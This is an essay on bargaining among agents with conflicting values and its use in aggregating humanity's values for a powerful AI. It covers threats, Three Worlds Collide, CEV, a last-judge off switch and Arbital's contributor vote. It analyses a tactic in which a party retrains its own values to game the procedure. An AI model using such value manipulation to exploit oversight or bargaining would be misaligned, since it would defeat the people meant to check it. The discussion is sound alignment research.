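Gauthier allows someone to pollute a river upstream of other people, because the polluter would do the same if nobody lived downstream and so does not gain from anyone's loss. Many conflicts between moral systems are like this. People who favour covering planets in factories may appal those who want planets left empty, but they don't build the factories in order to appal anyone.

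The proviso is attractive, but some parties to the bargain would reject its moral premise. A utilitarian may see no important difference between destroying someone's loaf of bread and refusing to give her one. A fanatic believes he has a duty to punish heretics, and a conqueror may believe victory gave him a right to what he took. A designer who imposes the proviso decides against all three, which is a problem if the point of bargaining was to avoid deciding which moral system is right.

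Gauthier would reply that the proviso follows from rational self-interest, since nobody will reliably keep an agreement made under coercion. But in his example, the former slaves stop serving because their masters gave up the means to coerce them. If A can still carry out its threat, B has good reason to go on accepting 1 unit instead of −9. And if an AI enforced the agreement, B's willingness to keep it would not matter. Gauthier's argument works best between parties that have roughly equal power and must rely on each other's good faith. In other cases the proviso needs a moral defence. A designer could reasonably offer one, but would have to admit that it favours some parties' values over others'.

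### Whether extrapolated parties could threaten

Threats may stop being a problem when the parties are extrapolated values. If a procedure only calculates an outcome from people's values, nobody has a chance to make threats. The designer can fix the baseline in advance, so no commitment can change it. Even if the procedure simulates negotiations, it could test whether each party would still do the harm if nobody else could ever learn of it or respond to it. This would distinguish A, which only wants better terms, from a sincere fanatic, who would do the harm anyway.

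Threats could still enter through the baseline. If the baseline is the world as it stands, a government could build a weapon that goes off automatically unless the AI gives that government favourable terms. The weapon would then be part of the baseline. Even if the AI ignored the weapon in its calculation, it could still go off unless the AI could disarm it.

Simulated negotiators might also make commitments if the rules allowed it. A reader of Diffractor's post objects to the claim that a threat isn't credible if its maker would regret carrying it out. In a game of Chicken, a party free to choose any policy can choose to drive straight ahead if talks fail, and may be right to do so if that policy gets it the best result.

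B can also choose a policy, such as announcing that it will accept A's demand for 9 units only 59 per cent of the time. A then expects 0.59 × 9 − 0.41 × 1 = 4.9 from threatening, compared with 5 from an even split, so A no longer gains by threatening. If A threatens anyway, B gets about −3.1 on average, much worse than the 1 unit it would get by always giving in. The policy helps B only if A learns of it before committing and responds sensibly. If both sides commit before learning each other's policy, they may end up with −10 each.

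B's policy also commits B to accept a loss in order to influence A. A procedure that ignored everything a party would do only for strategic reasons would have to ignore B's resistance as well as A's threat. It would also ignore people who reject an offer of 2 units out of 10 because they find it insulting, unless they care about fairness for its own sake. This may not matter if the procedure protects B in some other way, but then B depends entirely on the designer's choice of baseline.

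A party could also get round a ban on threats by changing what it wants. Suppose A knows that the procedure will ignore harm A doesn't want to do. Before the procedure runs, A trains itself to enjoy hurting B, so that the same act is worth +1 to it instead of −1. The act is now A's best response if talks fail, so it passes the best-response test and the baseline becomes (1, −9). An agreement improves the total by 18, so A gets all 10 units and B gets nothing. By its original values, A has doubled its share and gained more than it would have from the threat if threats were allowed, and it has to hurt B only if talks fail.

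The same reader makes this objection to Diffractor's first remedy, but doesn't think it very strong, because the scheme gives parties no reason to report their preferences honestly anyway. ROSE reduces the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the second hot-dog seller learned to enjoy doing $1,000 of damage as much as receiving $500, his ROSE value would rise from $120 to $620. Gauthier's proviso would exclude the damage no matter how much he enjoyed it.

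Extrapolation might undo changes like these. If A taught itself to hate B only to get more resources, A might give up the hatred after understanding itself better, much as Fred's plan to murder Steve is not part of his volition once extrapolated. The procedure could also use the values people had before they knew it was coming, so nobody could prepare for it.

But A could also train itself to approve of its hatred, and then it would not want to give the hatred up on reflection. An earlier cut-off date doesn't exclude hostility that people acquired long ago for similar reasons. It is dangerous to cheat someone who is known to take revenge whatever the consequences, so vengefulness can be useful to people who sincerely feel it, and parents or leaders may encourage it for that reason. Their grandchildren may want revenge for its own sake, without knowing that vengefulness is useful. These grandchildren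 are not making threats, and it would be hard to justify discarding their wish because of its origin while keeping gratitude or a sense of fairness, which also make people more useful to deal with.

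## Three species with incompatible ethics negotiate a compromise

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) centres on values that began as a way of enforcing a rule and that people now hold for their own sake. A human spaceship meets two alien civilisations whose moral systems conflict with ours and with each other. Yudkowsky wrote the story to illustrate points about metaethics and rational conduct. It is not evidence of how such a meeting would go, since he invented all three parties, but it spells out the terms of a deal, which formal models of bargaining rarely do.

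### What each species holds sacred

The humans call the first aliens Babyeaters. A Babyeater parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but about one. The first instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, explains how this became a moral duty. The Babyeaters' ancestors raised their young in shared pens but could not grow enough food for all of them. Each parent gained by adding children to the pen, but the tribe did better if it culled them, so tribes treated merciful parents as traitors. The emotions behind this rule later came to support honour and friendship too. In the Babyeaters' language, "good" literally means to eat children, and one symbol stands for both "wrong" and "mercy".

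By the time the adults eat them, the children can think and speak, and they protest. Their parents love them and consider the sacrifice holy. Present technology would let the Babyeaters limit themselves to one child each, but they choose not to.

The second aliens, the Superhappies, have rid themselves of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic conflict. They communicate through sex, which lets them share thoughts as well as pleasure. They feel other creatures' suffering as their own, so knowing that humans still suffer hurts them. Some officers on the human ship fear that people who could no longer feel pain would stop being human. The humans also can't bear to leave the Babyeater children to die.

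More information would not settle the species' moral disagreements. The ship's psychologist thinks the Babyeaters would exterminate themselves if anyone convinced them that eating children was wrong, because they have no concept of forgiveness.

### The terms on offer

The Superhappies are far more powerful than the other two species, but they want all three, including their own, to change their values part of the way, with compensation for each change.

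| Species | Gives up | Takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating children who are conscious; pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Eating children before they become conscious |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles | Having extra infants and eating most of them before they become conscious; the Superhappies' form of love |
| Superhappies | Their preference for simple pleasures | Complex pleasures, art and humour; having and eating extra infants, as humans would |

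The Superhappies even offer to give the unconscious young an instinct to run away and scream, so that the Babyeaters' ritual would look much the same.

Akon, who commands the human ship, notices that this is more generous than anything his crew had considered. They had discussed killing the Babyeaters, imprisoning them or leaving them alone, but not compensating them. The Superhappies also offer to compensate the Babyeaters with what they value most, which is sensible if the Babyeaters are at all like people. Tomasik notes that people seem less willing to compromise on a sacred value when offered money, but will sometimes concede one sacred value in return for another. The Babyeaters refuse anyway. The Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and prepare to impose the changes by force.

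The deal is less even-handed than it looks, because the Superhappies will accept more complex pleasures only if their total pleasure does not fall significantly. By their own standards, they give up very little. One reader of the story objected that the humans had no need for the Superhappies to learn to joke. The humans might have done better to ask for nothing in return and give up less themselves, losing only bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression. Another reader suggested turning pain off by default but letting anyone turn it back on. If both sides would prefer one of these arrangements, the Superhappies' plan is not Pareto-optimal, since moving everyone halfway on every issue can produce a result that nobody would have chosen.

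A third reader asked what would happen if the Superhappies kept meeting new species. Suppose they give each newcomer's values the same weight as their own current ones. After three meetings, their original values have a weight of one eighth, and the latest arrival's have one half. If all four species had met at once, each would have had a quarter. The result therefore depends on the order of the meetings, which has no moral significance.

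### Why the story has two endings

The ship's engineer discovers that the humans can make a star explode, which would cut the wormhole routes that pass through its system. If they blew up the star where they met the aliens, the crew would die, but the Superhappies could never reach the rest of humanity. The Superhappies could not reach the Babyeaters either, so the Babyeaters' children would go on dying.

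Akon accepts the offer instead. He thinks the Superhappies have cooperated as fairly as they could in a prisoner's dilemma and that humanity should do the same. The Superhappies take his answer as strong evidence of what other human decision-makers would say, much as players do in Hofstadter's game. In the first ending, *Normal Ending*, humanity accepts the bargain.

In the other ending, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity considers Akon perfectly sane but drugs him anyway, because Akon would keep his word. The crew returns to the human colony of Huygens and blows up its sun. This cuts the Superhappies off from humanity but leaves their route to the Babyeaters open. Fifteen billion people live in the colony, and there is time to evacuate only a small fraction of them.

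The endings depend partly on whether humanity should honour a promise to a party that has behaved well, and partly on how much it would sacrifice to stay as it is. They also depend on the Superhappies having chosen their terms without knowing that humans could escape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity values its present way of life with Huygens intact at 100, the same without Huygens at 80, and the Superhappies' terms at 60. A milder deal worth 90 would have been better for humans than blowing up Huygens's star, and the Superhappies, who hate suffering, might well have preferred it to the deaths of billions. Tomasik cites Fearon's argument that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement to a war. But the crew could hardly reveal what they knew, since the Superhappies could have destroyed their ship before it got away.

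### Compromises that leave the parties as they are

The Superhappies' plan changes the parties themselves. Most compromises change only what happens in the world, and the three species could have considered several of that kind.

The three species could have divided the available worlds, with each following its own customs on its share. This works well for values that concern one's own life, but it doesn't address the humans' main complaint, because they object to the killing wherever it happens. Dividing territory is easier before anyone has settled it. Tomasik suggests that rival human factions could agree on the future of the reachable universe before sending out the first self-replicating probes. They could divide it into regions, or spread a single mixed design everywhere, which would prevent anyone from cheating by colonising more than their share. Later negotiations would be very slow.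 Our supercluster is 110 million light years across, so if delegates met at its centre, the farthest regions would wait about 110 million years between sending their representatives and hearing the decision.

Mutual restraint requires less of the parties. When the human and Babyeater ships first meet, neither raises the shield that would protect it from the other, and Akon assumes that any species in space must understand the prisoner's dilemma. His pilot points out that the Babyeaters' shield would have been useless against the stronger human ship, so the Babyeaters gave up nothing by leaving it down. Restraint is more convincing when both sides give something up. Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord, that charities for and against gun control should cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. The deal between Jane's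 opposed theories over malaria nets was similar, but the charities control their own money, so each would need some assurance that the other would keep to the agreement.

Tomasik had not heard of any organisation doing this, and he suggests several reasons. Each side may believe that its own dollars achieve more, and so refuse to cancel them one for one. Opposing groups may not exactly offset each other, since Planned Parenthood, for example, lobbies but also provides medical services. Some donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy.

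A lottery, in which chance decides whose values govern everything, gives each side the same prospects as a fight at the same odds, without the damage. Few people would choose a lottery over a reasonable share for certain, but Tomasik describes an agent who would. It thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size, so half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. A coin toss for everything is worth half as much as the whole, which is twice as much as a guaranteed half.

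Merging is harder to judge than any of these, because it changes the people who will later judge it. Tomasik repeats an example about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want to kill people now. After the merger in Yudkowsky's story, humans would approve of eating infants, but they would also have approved if the Babyeaters had converted them completely. Their later approval doesn't show that they got a good deal, so each party has to judge a merger by the values it has beforehand.

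Even a merger with agreed weights may leave one party with nothing, since a weighted sum can be highest when the party with the larger weight gets everything. If paperclips have twice the weight of staples and both need the same amount of metal, the merged agent would make only paperclips, whereas Tomasik suggests that this weighting should give paperclips two thirds of the resources.

### Trading one issue for another

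When the parties have different priorities, they can do much better than splitting every issue evenly. Suppose A and B hold different moral systems and disagree about two issues, and each distributes 10 points between the issues according to how much they matter. A puts 9 points on the first issue and 1 on the second, and B does the reverse. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 5 points, but if each decides the issue it cares about more, each gets 9.

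In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord describes exchanges like this, in which people with different moral views each think the world is better afterward. Neither has to persuade the other. An extreme example comes from a 2025 debate about "deep democracy", which would give weight to everyone's values in deciding the future. One person cares a great deal about the suffering of wild animals and not at all about hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Another cares only about hedonium. They should agree to end the suffering of wild animals and make lots of hedonium. A bargain about wildlife alone would leave out what the second person wants in return. This is the problem of small worlds that Jenny faced.

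Unequal power changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight over both issues, so that without a deal A expects 8 points and B expects 2. If each decides its own issue, both get 9, and this is still the outcome under Nash's rule because A would gain only 1 point by taking over B's issue, while B would lose 9. If we weight the parties by their power, A gets its own issue and about 42 per cent of B's, which gives A 9.4 points and B 5.2.

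Two sides may be able to compromise even within a single issue. Tomasik imagines a race to build the first artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering they contain, and animal welfarists, who would eliminate most habitats to end that suffering. The winner decides what happens to the ecosystems. Each side has an even chance and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50. But the ecologists may care more about big, majestic animals and the diversity of species than about termites. The welfarists could remove the animals that the ecologists would miss least, keep some of every species, and replace others with robots or simulations that don't suffer. If each side considers this 60 per cent as good as total victory, each gets 60 instead of an expected 50.

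The weaker side can also gain from compromise. Tomasik considers a case where the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight. Assuming a particular curve of possible compromises, he finds that Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, compared with 80 and 20 from fighting. However, he warns his own side against settling too early. Few people try to reduce the suffering of wild animals today, but he expects the movement to grow, so it may get less by settling now than it could later.

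### When there is less to gain

Attitudes to risk make a large difference. Many people would be satisfied if one immortal copy of themselves survived, which would take a negligible part of the universe's resources. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything could swap it for a near certainty of getting what she most wants. Tomasik compares this to insurance, which benefits both sides even though only the customer is averse to risk. Satisfying people who mainly want humanity to survive would also take few resources.

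Risk-neutral parties gain nothing from replacing a gamble with a guaranteed share equal to its expected value, but they can gain from trade if they need different resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, paperclip maximisers want planets for their iron and carbon, while their rivals want stars to power simulations of happy lives, so they can exchange planets for stars. But if one party wants only paperclips, the other wants only staples, and both need the same metal, neither prefers a guaranteed split to a lottery at the same odds. They could still both gain if the staple maximiser found a way to fit paperclips inside its staples and offered to do so in return for more metal.

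Trade between issues also becomes less valuable as the parties' priorities converge. If A and B have different main issues but put only 6 points on each, letting each party decide its main issue gives both 6 points, compared with 5 from an even split. If they both put 9 points on the same issue and want opposite things, the one who decides it gets 9 points and the other gets 1, so the average is still 5. Parties with directly opposed values may have nothing to gain from a deal except the resources they would have spent opposing each other, as with the gun-control charities.

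Two other kinds of value make compromise difficult. A party that needs all the resources, like the agent who wants one enormous brain, may prefer a gamble to any share it could realistically get. A party that wants to forbid a practice everywhere can't be satisfied with a territory of its own. If its opponents regard the practice as a duty, they may refuse to stop whatever they are offered. Forethought's hope that trade can make up for incomplete moral agreement depends on values like these being rare, or on their holders having other priorities they would trade for.

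### Bargains that permit an atrocity

A bargain can be fair to both parties and still allow something that one of them considers monstrous. In one of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its machines with a method that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. The two sides agree that the company may use the method only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This greatly reduces the suffering, but to someone who regards the method as torture, the agreement still lets a committee authorise it.

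Trade can sometimes end a practice that a compromise would only reduce. Tomasik also imagines Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Opponents of slavery are so much more powerful that Tomasik expects a compromise to be more than 99 per cent against it. The opponents could also give Joe a couple of shirts in return for letting them persuade him. This is better, because nobody should accept even 1 per cent of slavery if such a small trade would remove it. A party horrified by a practice will usually give up a lot to end it, which helps whenever the other side is willing to trade.

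But however much opponents hate a practice, they can't negotiate its end unless they can offer its followers enough in return. Suppose the practice will continue unless the parties agree to end it, and its followers would lose 10 by their own values if it ended. A deal is possible if the most their opponents can offer is worth 12 to the followers, but if it is worth only 8, the practice continues in full.

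The Superhappies' plan would save the Babyeaters' children, but only because the Superhappies intend to impose it. The Babyeaters would regard it as an atrocity, since it abolishes the sacrifice on which their morality rests. By their values, it leaves them worse off than if nobody had come, so for them it is not a bargain. One reader argued that the Superhappies should at least have kept improving their offer until the Babyeaters would accept it. If no acceptable offer exists, insisting on the Babyeaters' consent means letting the children die.

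A defender of compromise can reply that signing a treaty doesn't mean approving of everything it allows. Suppose the humans have an even chance of winning a war and ending the practice, while a treaty would reduce the number of conscious children eaten by 60 per cent. The treaty saves more children on average, and the humans can go on condemning the remaining deaths. Tomasik argues more generally that compromises reflect power whether or not we like it. This is a good reason for a party to sign if it can't do better. It is a much weaker reason for someone designing an AI that could prevent the practice without a war, because that designer couldn't blame the balance of power for choosing a bargaining rule under which the killing continues.

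The most direct objection to such a bargain is that the children who would die have no part in negotiating it. They could be included, and since they outnumber their parents by about a hundred to one and nearly all of them face death, almost any change would benefit them. But extrapolating their values might not save them. The human crew worry that any children they rescue will grow up wanting to eat their own children. A child who begs for its life today might come to honour the custom that would have killed it, once it was older and understood its culture better. An AI that acted on the child's extrapolated volition would then have to choose between the child's present wish to live and the values it would hold as an adult.

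## A selfish majority, and who may refuse the result

The Babyeaters' children beg for their lives, but the adults make the rules. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that extrapolated humans might make similar rules. Perhaps only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind when extrapolated. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80 per cent from voting to send themselves to hell, but they might vote to let people with computing power do anything they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. None of the voters would suffer under this rule, though the kind fifth would find it monstrous.

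Yudkowsky doubts that most people lack any wish to be better than they are, though he calls his reasons worthless. He also argues that anyone who thinks other people are rotten must be comparing them with something nicer, and that this nicer picture came from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of people that recoils from a bad outcome. His argument shows that the objector has a standard extrapolation could use, but not that the other 80 per cent share it.

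### What a kind minority can offer

Arbital describes a harsher case, in which 90 per cent of extrapolated people want rights for themselves and the freedom to own artificial people as slaves. It assumes they gain enough from this to overcome even a strong minority in a moral parliament.

That may not take much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 90 per cent value resources in proportion to the amount, and that going without slaves makes those resources worth a certain percentage less to them. Under a random-dictator baseline, the majority takes everything and keeps slaves if it wins. If the minority wins, it bans slavery and shares the resources equally among all living people. In return for a ban, the minority can offer at most its whole claim to resources. The majority will accept only if going without slaves reduces the value of the resources to it by no more than about 1.1 per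 cent.

If the minority would instead keep everything for itself after winning, the limit rises to 10 per cent. A minority has more bargaining power when its opponents have more to fear from its victory, so a hateful minority has more than the fair-minded one.

### Why the procedure has no bill of rights

Yudkowsky refuses to have the programmers forbid slavery and torture in advance, in an exchange with the same reader who raised the libertarian objection. An AI has no record of inalienable rights to consult apart from people's beliefs about them. If most extrapolated people don't believe in a certain right, writing it in lets a minority overrule them. He asks whether the reader would want a minority to have that power over him. The reader replies that he wants the minority to have power only over themselves. Yudkowsky answers that this would mean choosing an individual procedure on everyone's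 behalf.

Neither of them discusses how this applies to beings that someone creates in order to torture them. A ban would give the minority power over what other people do with their own computers, but without one, those people have power over the beings, who have no vote.

Yudkowsky also distrusts his own judgement, and says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each right had an independent 70 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of all ten being correct would be less than 3 per cent. He guesses that extrapolated humanity will write its own bill of rights, perhaps binding its descendants forever, and will then complain that nobody should have put those rights to a vote.

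The argument from error is weaker against a single prohibition. A programmer who is 99 per cent sure that nobody should torture sentient beings for fun could include only that rule and leave out the other nine. But the al-Qaeda programmers in Yudkowsky's story might be just as sure of a rule of their own, and the first programmer would have to give up his exception to deny them theirs.

### A Last Judge with an off switch

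The programmers may still refuse to run the result, but they may not change it. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Changing the outcome would amount to taking over the world, while anyone may decline to take part in a project. He therefore allows for the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who can answer only yes or no.

Arbital suggests having a volunteer review the predicted future in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects it. This would stop the programmers from learning what the volunteer saw and using it to steer the next attempt. Arbital also warns that the predicted future might contain material that could take over the mind of anyone who looked at it.

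Even a safe look at the future might mislead the judge, because a good future would probably be shocking. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people in 1800. Most abolitionists would have been glad that slavery had ended but recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake. Suppose good and bad futures are equally likely, and a judge would reject 90 per cent of the bad ones and 60 per cent of the good ones. A rejection then raises the probability that the future is bad only from 50 to 60 per cent. An approval is better evidence, since it lowers that probability from 50 to 20 per cent.

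Yudkowsky argues that saying no before the AI starts leaves humanity no worse off. But elsewhere in the paper he says that, as things stand, a badly designed AI will destroy the Earth on an unknown date. If he is right, stopping a flawed plan may allow someone else to carry out a worse one. The judge, who can give only one answer, would have to weigh that risk too.

After a refusal, the programmers could try another starting point, such as an idealised human with an initial push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two equal possibilities. Sixteen attempts would give the programmers four bits, and he thinks anyone who needed more than three would be incompetent. But the number of bits doesn't measure how much the choices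 matter, since one choice between a future with torture and one without it could matter more than a million choices about pizza toppings.

Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a last judge can't make a bad goal worth pursuing. Designers can attach a judge to any AI, and the judge may fail. In the comments on his earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he gives the example of an AI built to reduce suffering, which would kill everyone because dead people don't suffer. An off switch might prevent this, but building the AI would still be a needless risk. Yudkowsky's judge is easier to justify, since nobody knows in advance whether humanity's extrapolated wishes are good or bad. For the same reason, the designers shouldn't start by assuming those wishes are good.

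### A vote for the contributors

Arbital later proposed replacing this living judge with the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. These are the people who fund it or work on it, and perhaps those who could have opposed it but chose not to. The process works as follows:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone and works out a plan.
2. It extrapolates the contributors, weighted by their contributions. This second extrapolation can only accept or reject the plan as a whole, and if it accepts, the AI carries out the plan.
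3. If it rejects the plan, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it drops the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate others' wishes or care about their welfare.
4. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this fallback plan. If it accepts, the AI carries the plan out. If it rejects this one too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

There are three possible results, so this gives the contributors the same 1.6 bits that Yudkowsky would give the programmers.

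How much each contributor's vote counts depends on how one measures contribution. Arbital suggests some mix of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did as a share of what they could have done. Someone who gives $1,000 of her $2,000 gives half her money, while someone with $1 billion who gives $1 million gives 0.1% of his. By the last measure, her vote counts 500 times as much as his, but if only the amount matters, his counts 1,000 times as much as hers.

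Extrapolated contributors should be less easily shocked by a good future than a living judge would be, and nobody alive has to see the plan and be tempted to interfere. But a fault in the extrapolation method could spoil both the plan and the vote on it. The extrapolated contributors might then approve a plan that any living person would reject. Cederborg makes a similar objection to using an extrapolated person as a last judge.

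### Deleting strategy from the vote

Arbital proposes deleting strategic thoughts at each stage. When the AI extrapolates everyone's values, it must remove any concern about whether the plan will pass the contributors' vote. Otherwise the extrapolated people would foresee the vote and adjust to it, and the vote could shape the plan even if no one rejected anything.

The contributors' extrapolation must likewise ignore the chance of getting something better by refusing. Suppose the main plan is worth 6 to the contributors, the fallback 9 and a shutdown 0, and they consider anything below 3 too horrible to allow. If they vote strategically, they reject the main plan to get the fallback. If everyone else foresees this, they have to propose a main plan worth at least 9 to the contributors. The contributors could then use their off switch to shape the main plan, not just to stop a horrible one.

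Without strategic thoughts, the contributors accept the plan worth 6. But deleting those thoughts can also hurt them. If the main plan is worth 2 and the fallback is worth 1, they reject both and get a shutdown worth 0. If the majority also preferred its own plan to a shutdown, as it presumably did, the shutdown leaves both sides worse off than a plan they could have had, so it is not Pareto-optimal.

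The rule also needs a meaning for "too horrible" that doesn't depend on the alternatives. A utility function has no natural zero, so preferences alone don't determine where to put the threshold of 3. Arbital defends the final refusal by saying that fairness doesn't oblige contributors to run something they would regret having built. To regret building it, they would have to compare the plan with a world in which they never built it, which is close to the comparison that the voters have to ignore.

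### Whether the people left out can complain

According to Arbital, the fallback is meant to have "poetic justice". If it is acceptable to act unilaterally, the contributors may unilaterally remove the parts of people that would do so. Alice might demand that the AI altruistically include the part of her that would take over if it could. Arbital's answer is that the AI has already tried including that part, and that after a bad enough result, Alice has no coherent grounds that others could share for objecting to its removal.

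This works against a plain egoist. Dennis, who wants to own the world, can still consistently object that the fallback is bad for him, but he can't give anyone else a reason to accept the objection. If he argues that everyone should have a say, he is appealing to a rule he would break himself.

A believer has a better reply. He can say that only people who know the moral truth may act alone. He can apply this rule to everyone without contradiction and conclude that he may exclude the contributors but they may not exclude him. The contributors think he is wrong about the moral truth, but such an error would not make his position inconsistent.

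It is also unclear whom the fallback removes. Some people care about others' welfare but would impose their own idea of it without asking what those others want. Arbital sometimes describes the people the fallback would remove as having no concern for others, which would let these paternalists stay. But its more detailed version may exclude them for failing to extrapolate others' wishes.

More seriously, the fallback may fail to exclude the slave owners. In Arbital's example, they want rights for themselves and might happily extend them to everyone now alive. They could pass a test of how they would treat other voters, because their victims are artificial people who don't exist yet. If the test counts only living people as "others", the fallback keeps the same majority and may produce much the same plan. The contributors would then reject it again, and the AI would shut down. If the test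 also covers future beings, it may stop the slavery, but then the process protects beings who have no vote.

### Why everyone now alive

The slaves have no vote because Arbital's proposal is to extrapolate only people who are now alive. Its first argument against including other mammals is that doing so might build in a mistake. If it is right to count animals' wishes, most extrapolated people will see this and choose to count them. If they don't, Arbital argues that this undermines the case for forcing them to. Its second argument is that extrapolated animals might want terrible things, such as to rule the world as God-Emperors while other animals suffer.

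Arbital admits that both arguments would equally justify extrapolating only the contributors. The contributors too could be wrong to include everyone else, and they could care about other people without adopting those people's values. Arbital therefore relies on a third argument, about conflict. Animals don't sponsor the project or permit it to go ahead, and they won't be angry, as humans may be, if someone tries to take over the world.

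The other cases depend largely on the same argument. Sapient beings elsewhere in the universe might have values as alien to us as an ichneumon wasp's, and they aren't here to protest. The dead are harder to exclude, because their values are probably much like ours and some of them contributed. Arbital mentions the mathematician I. J. Good and the physicist Leo Szilard. It answers that a supermajority of the living can vote to include Szilard, and that he can't object if they don't.

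By that standard, young children and tribes that have never heard of AI should have no vote either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems more unkind than ignoring the dead, because they will live in the resulting future, and because their relatives might take offence. These are decent reasons, but they don't fit well with the earlier ones. Many animals will live in that future too, as will any artificial people the majority creates.

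The remaining argument for "everyone now alive" is its simplicity. It is easy to state, and people who disagree about almost everything might still settle on it because each expects the others to. Arbital adds that before anyone knows what the extrapolations contain, Alice would have trouble convincing strangers who prefer Bob's values to hers that her extrapolated values are closer to their own than Bob's are. If she can't convince them, they may as well count everyone.

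Adding future beings to the electorate would protect the slaves, but how many future beings exist, and what they want, depends on the plan the voters choose. If every future being had a vote, a person could gain influence by planning to create a billion minds that agreed with him. Giving those beings rights without votes would avoid this, but Yudkowsky refused to write such rights into the procedure.

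### Weights and the reason to defect

A commenter on Arbital's page doubts that "everyone now alive" is an obvious enough answer to settle whose values to include. One person may want equal weight for each living human, and another may want it for every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. A rich person may prefer weights based on present influence. Someone old-fashioned may include everyone who has ever lived, and a woman with many children may include people in future generations. The commenter thinks none of these is a strong point of agreement.

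The commenter suggests that if the aim is to avoid a conflict over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights would drastically reduce the influence of almost all researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs. The builders' dilemma is worse if they have to give up so much influence to be fair.

Whether they would defect depends on what they want. Suppose a project with 1,000 members has a 5 per cent chance of taking control of the future, gets nothing if it fails, and would get one eight-millionth of the influence under equal weights. If its members value influence in proportion to how much they have, the gamble is worth 400,000 times as much to them as their equal share. If they mainly want comfortable lives, an equal share of a rich future might be worth 90 per cent as much to them as having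 everything, and they would be foolish to gamble. The commenter accepts that enough resources could remove conflicts between people who only want comfortable lives.

There may also be no set of weights that satisfies everyone. If three projects each believe they have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each wants influence in proportion, their demands add up to 150 per cent. Giving influence only to those with the power to defect may be good advice for avoiding a war, but it leaves infants, uncontacted tribes and tortured artificial people with none.

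The three-stage process concedes something to the powerful by letting contributors refuse a result they consider horrible, but it gives them no extra influence over an acceptable one. This may satisfy a researcher who fears a selfish majority, but not an investor who wants more of the future for himself.

Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea of giving more weight to wise and kind people. If the programmers define wisdom and kindness, they take control by proxy, just as the al-Qaeda programmers would if they told an AI to extrapolate only the wise men they had selected. He would rather extrapolate everyone towards the people they wish they were. In the 80/20 case, this works only if the 80 per cent wish to be kinder.

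### A say over preferences about oneself

Most of these proposals concern who has a vote and who can stop the result. Cederborg instead asks how the AI comes to have preferences about an ordinary person, Steve. A capable AI will find ways around obstacles, so once it wants to hurt Steve, other protections may fail. Cederborg therefore thinks each person needs "meaningful influence" over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

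He argues that no AI can both meet this condition and do what a group wants. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants Dave to stop being that sort of person. They all feel equally strongly, agree about everything else, and have no views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants changes Dave, whereas one that gives him meaningful influence over preferences about him leaves him alone.

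This rules out only designs that let the group override Dave. If a bargain's baseline left Dave as he is, he could refuse the result, but by Cederborg's definition an AI that respected his refusal would not be doing what the group wants.

Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. Gregg may want to upload his mind to a computer and let all his cells die. An AI that helps him do this has understood what he wants, even though the result is bad for his cells. In the same way, an AI could carry out a group's will correctly and still be terrible for its members. The analogy is limited because Gregg had wishes before anyone built the AI, whereas a divided group has no single will until someone chooses how to combine its members' wishes. If the result hurts Steve, he therefore can't object that the designers misread humanity's true will.

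Cederborg considers a fix to the moral parliament that, much like giving everyone a veto, would allow only actions that make nobody worse off. He argues that this would rule out every possible action, including doing nothing, because among billions of people each one makes someone worse off. Influence over preferences about oneself is narrower than a veto. Steve couldn't use it to block other people's wishes about a distant galaxy merely because he disliked those wishes.

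Under Cederborg's rule, a preference about Steve that shows concern for his well-being counts even without his approval. This may admit preferences that the condition was meant to exclude. If everyone else thinks that cracking his knuckles is bad for Dave, their wish to change him shows concern for his well-being, so the AI may count it. The Superhappies wanted to remove human pain for much the same reason. Requiring Dave's approval in every case would protect him from this, but would also stop the AI from counting other people's wish to save him from a danger he refused to believe in.

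A commenter on the later post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, objects that nobody is likely to build an AI for all humanity first, because developers will find it easier to build one that follows instructions and will prefer one that serves their own goals. Cederborg answers that an AI serving everyone could still come later, perhaps because a coalition of governments strong enough to enforce a global pause decides what to build next. That possibility is a good reason to study the condition now, but it gives powerful people no motive to accept the condition.

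The condition also gives the victims in Yudkowsky's 80/20 case little protection. Cederborg would give influence to each person the AI extrapolates, which excludes the beings the majority wants to create and torture. The 20 per cent could still object on their behalf, but the 80 per cent could outvote them.

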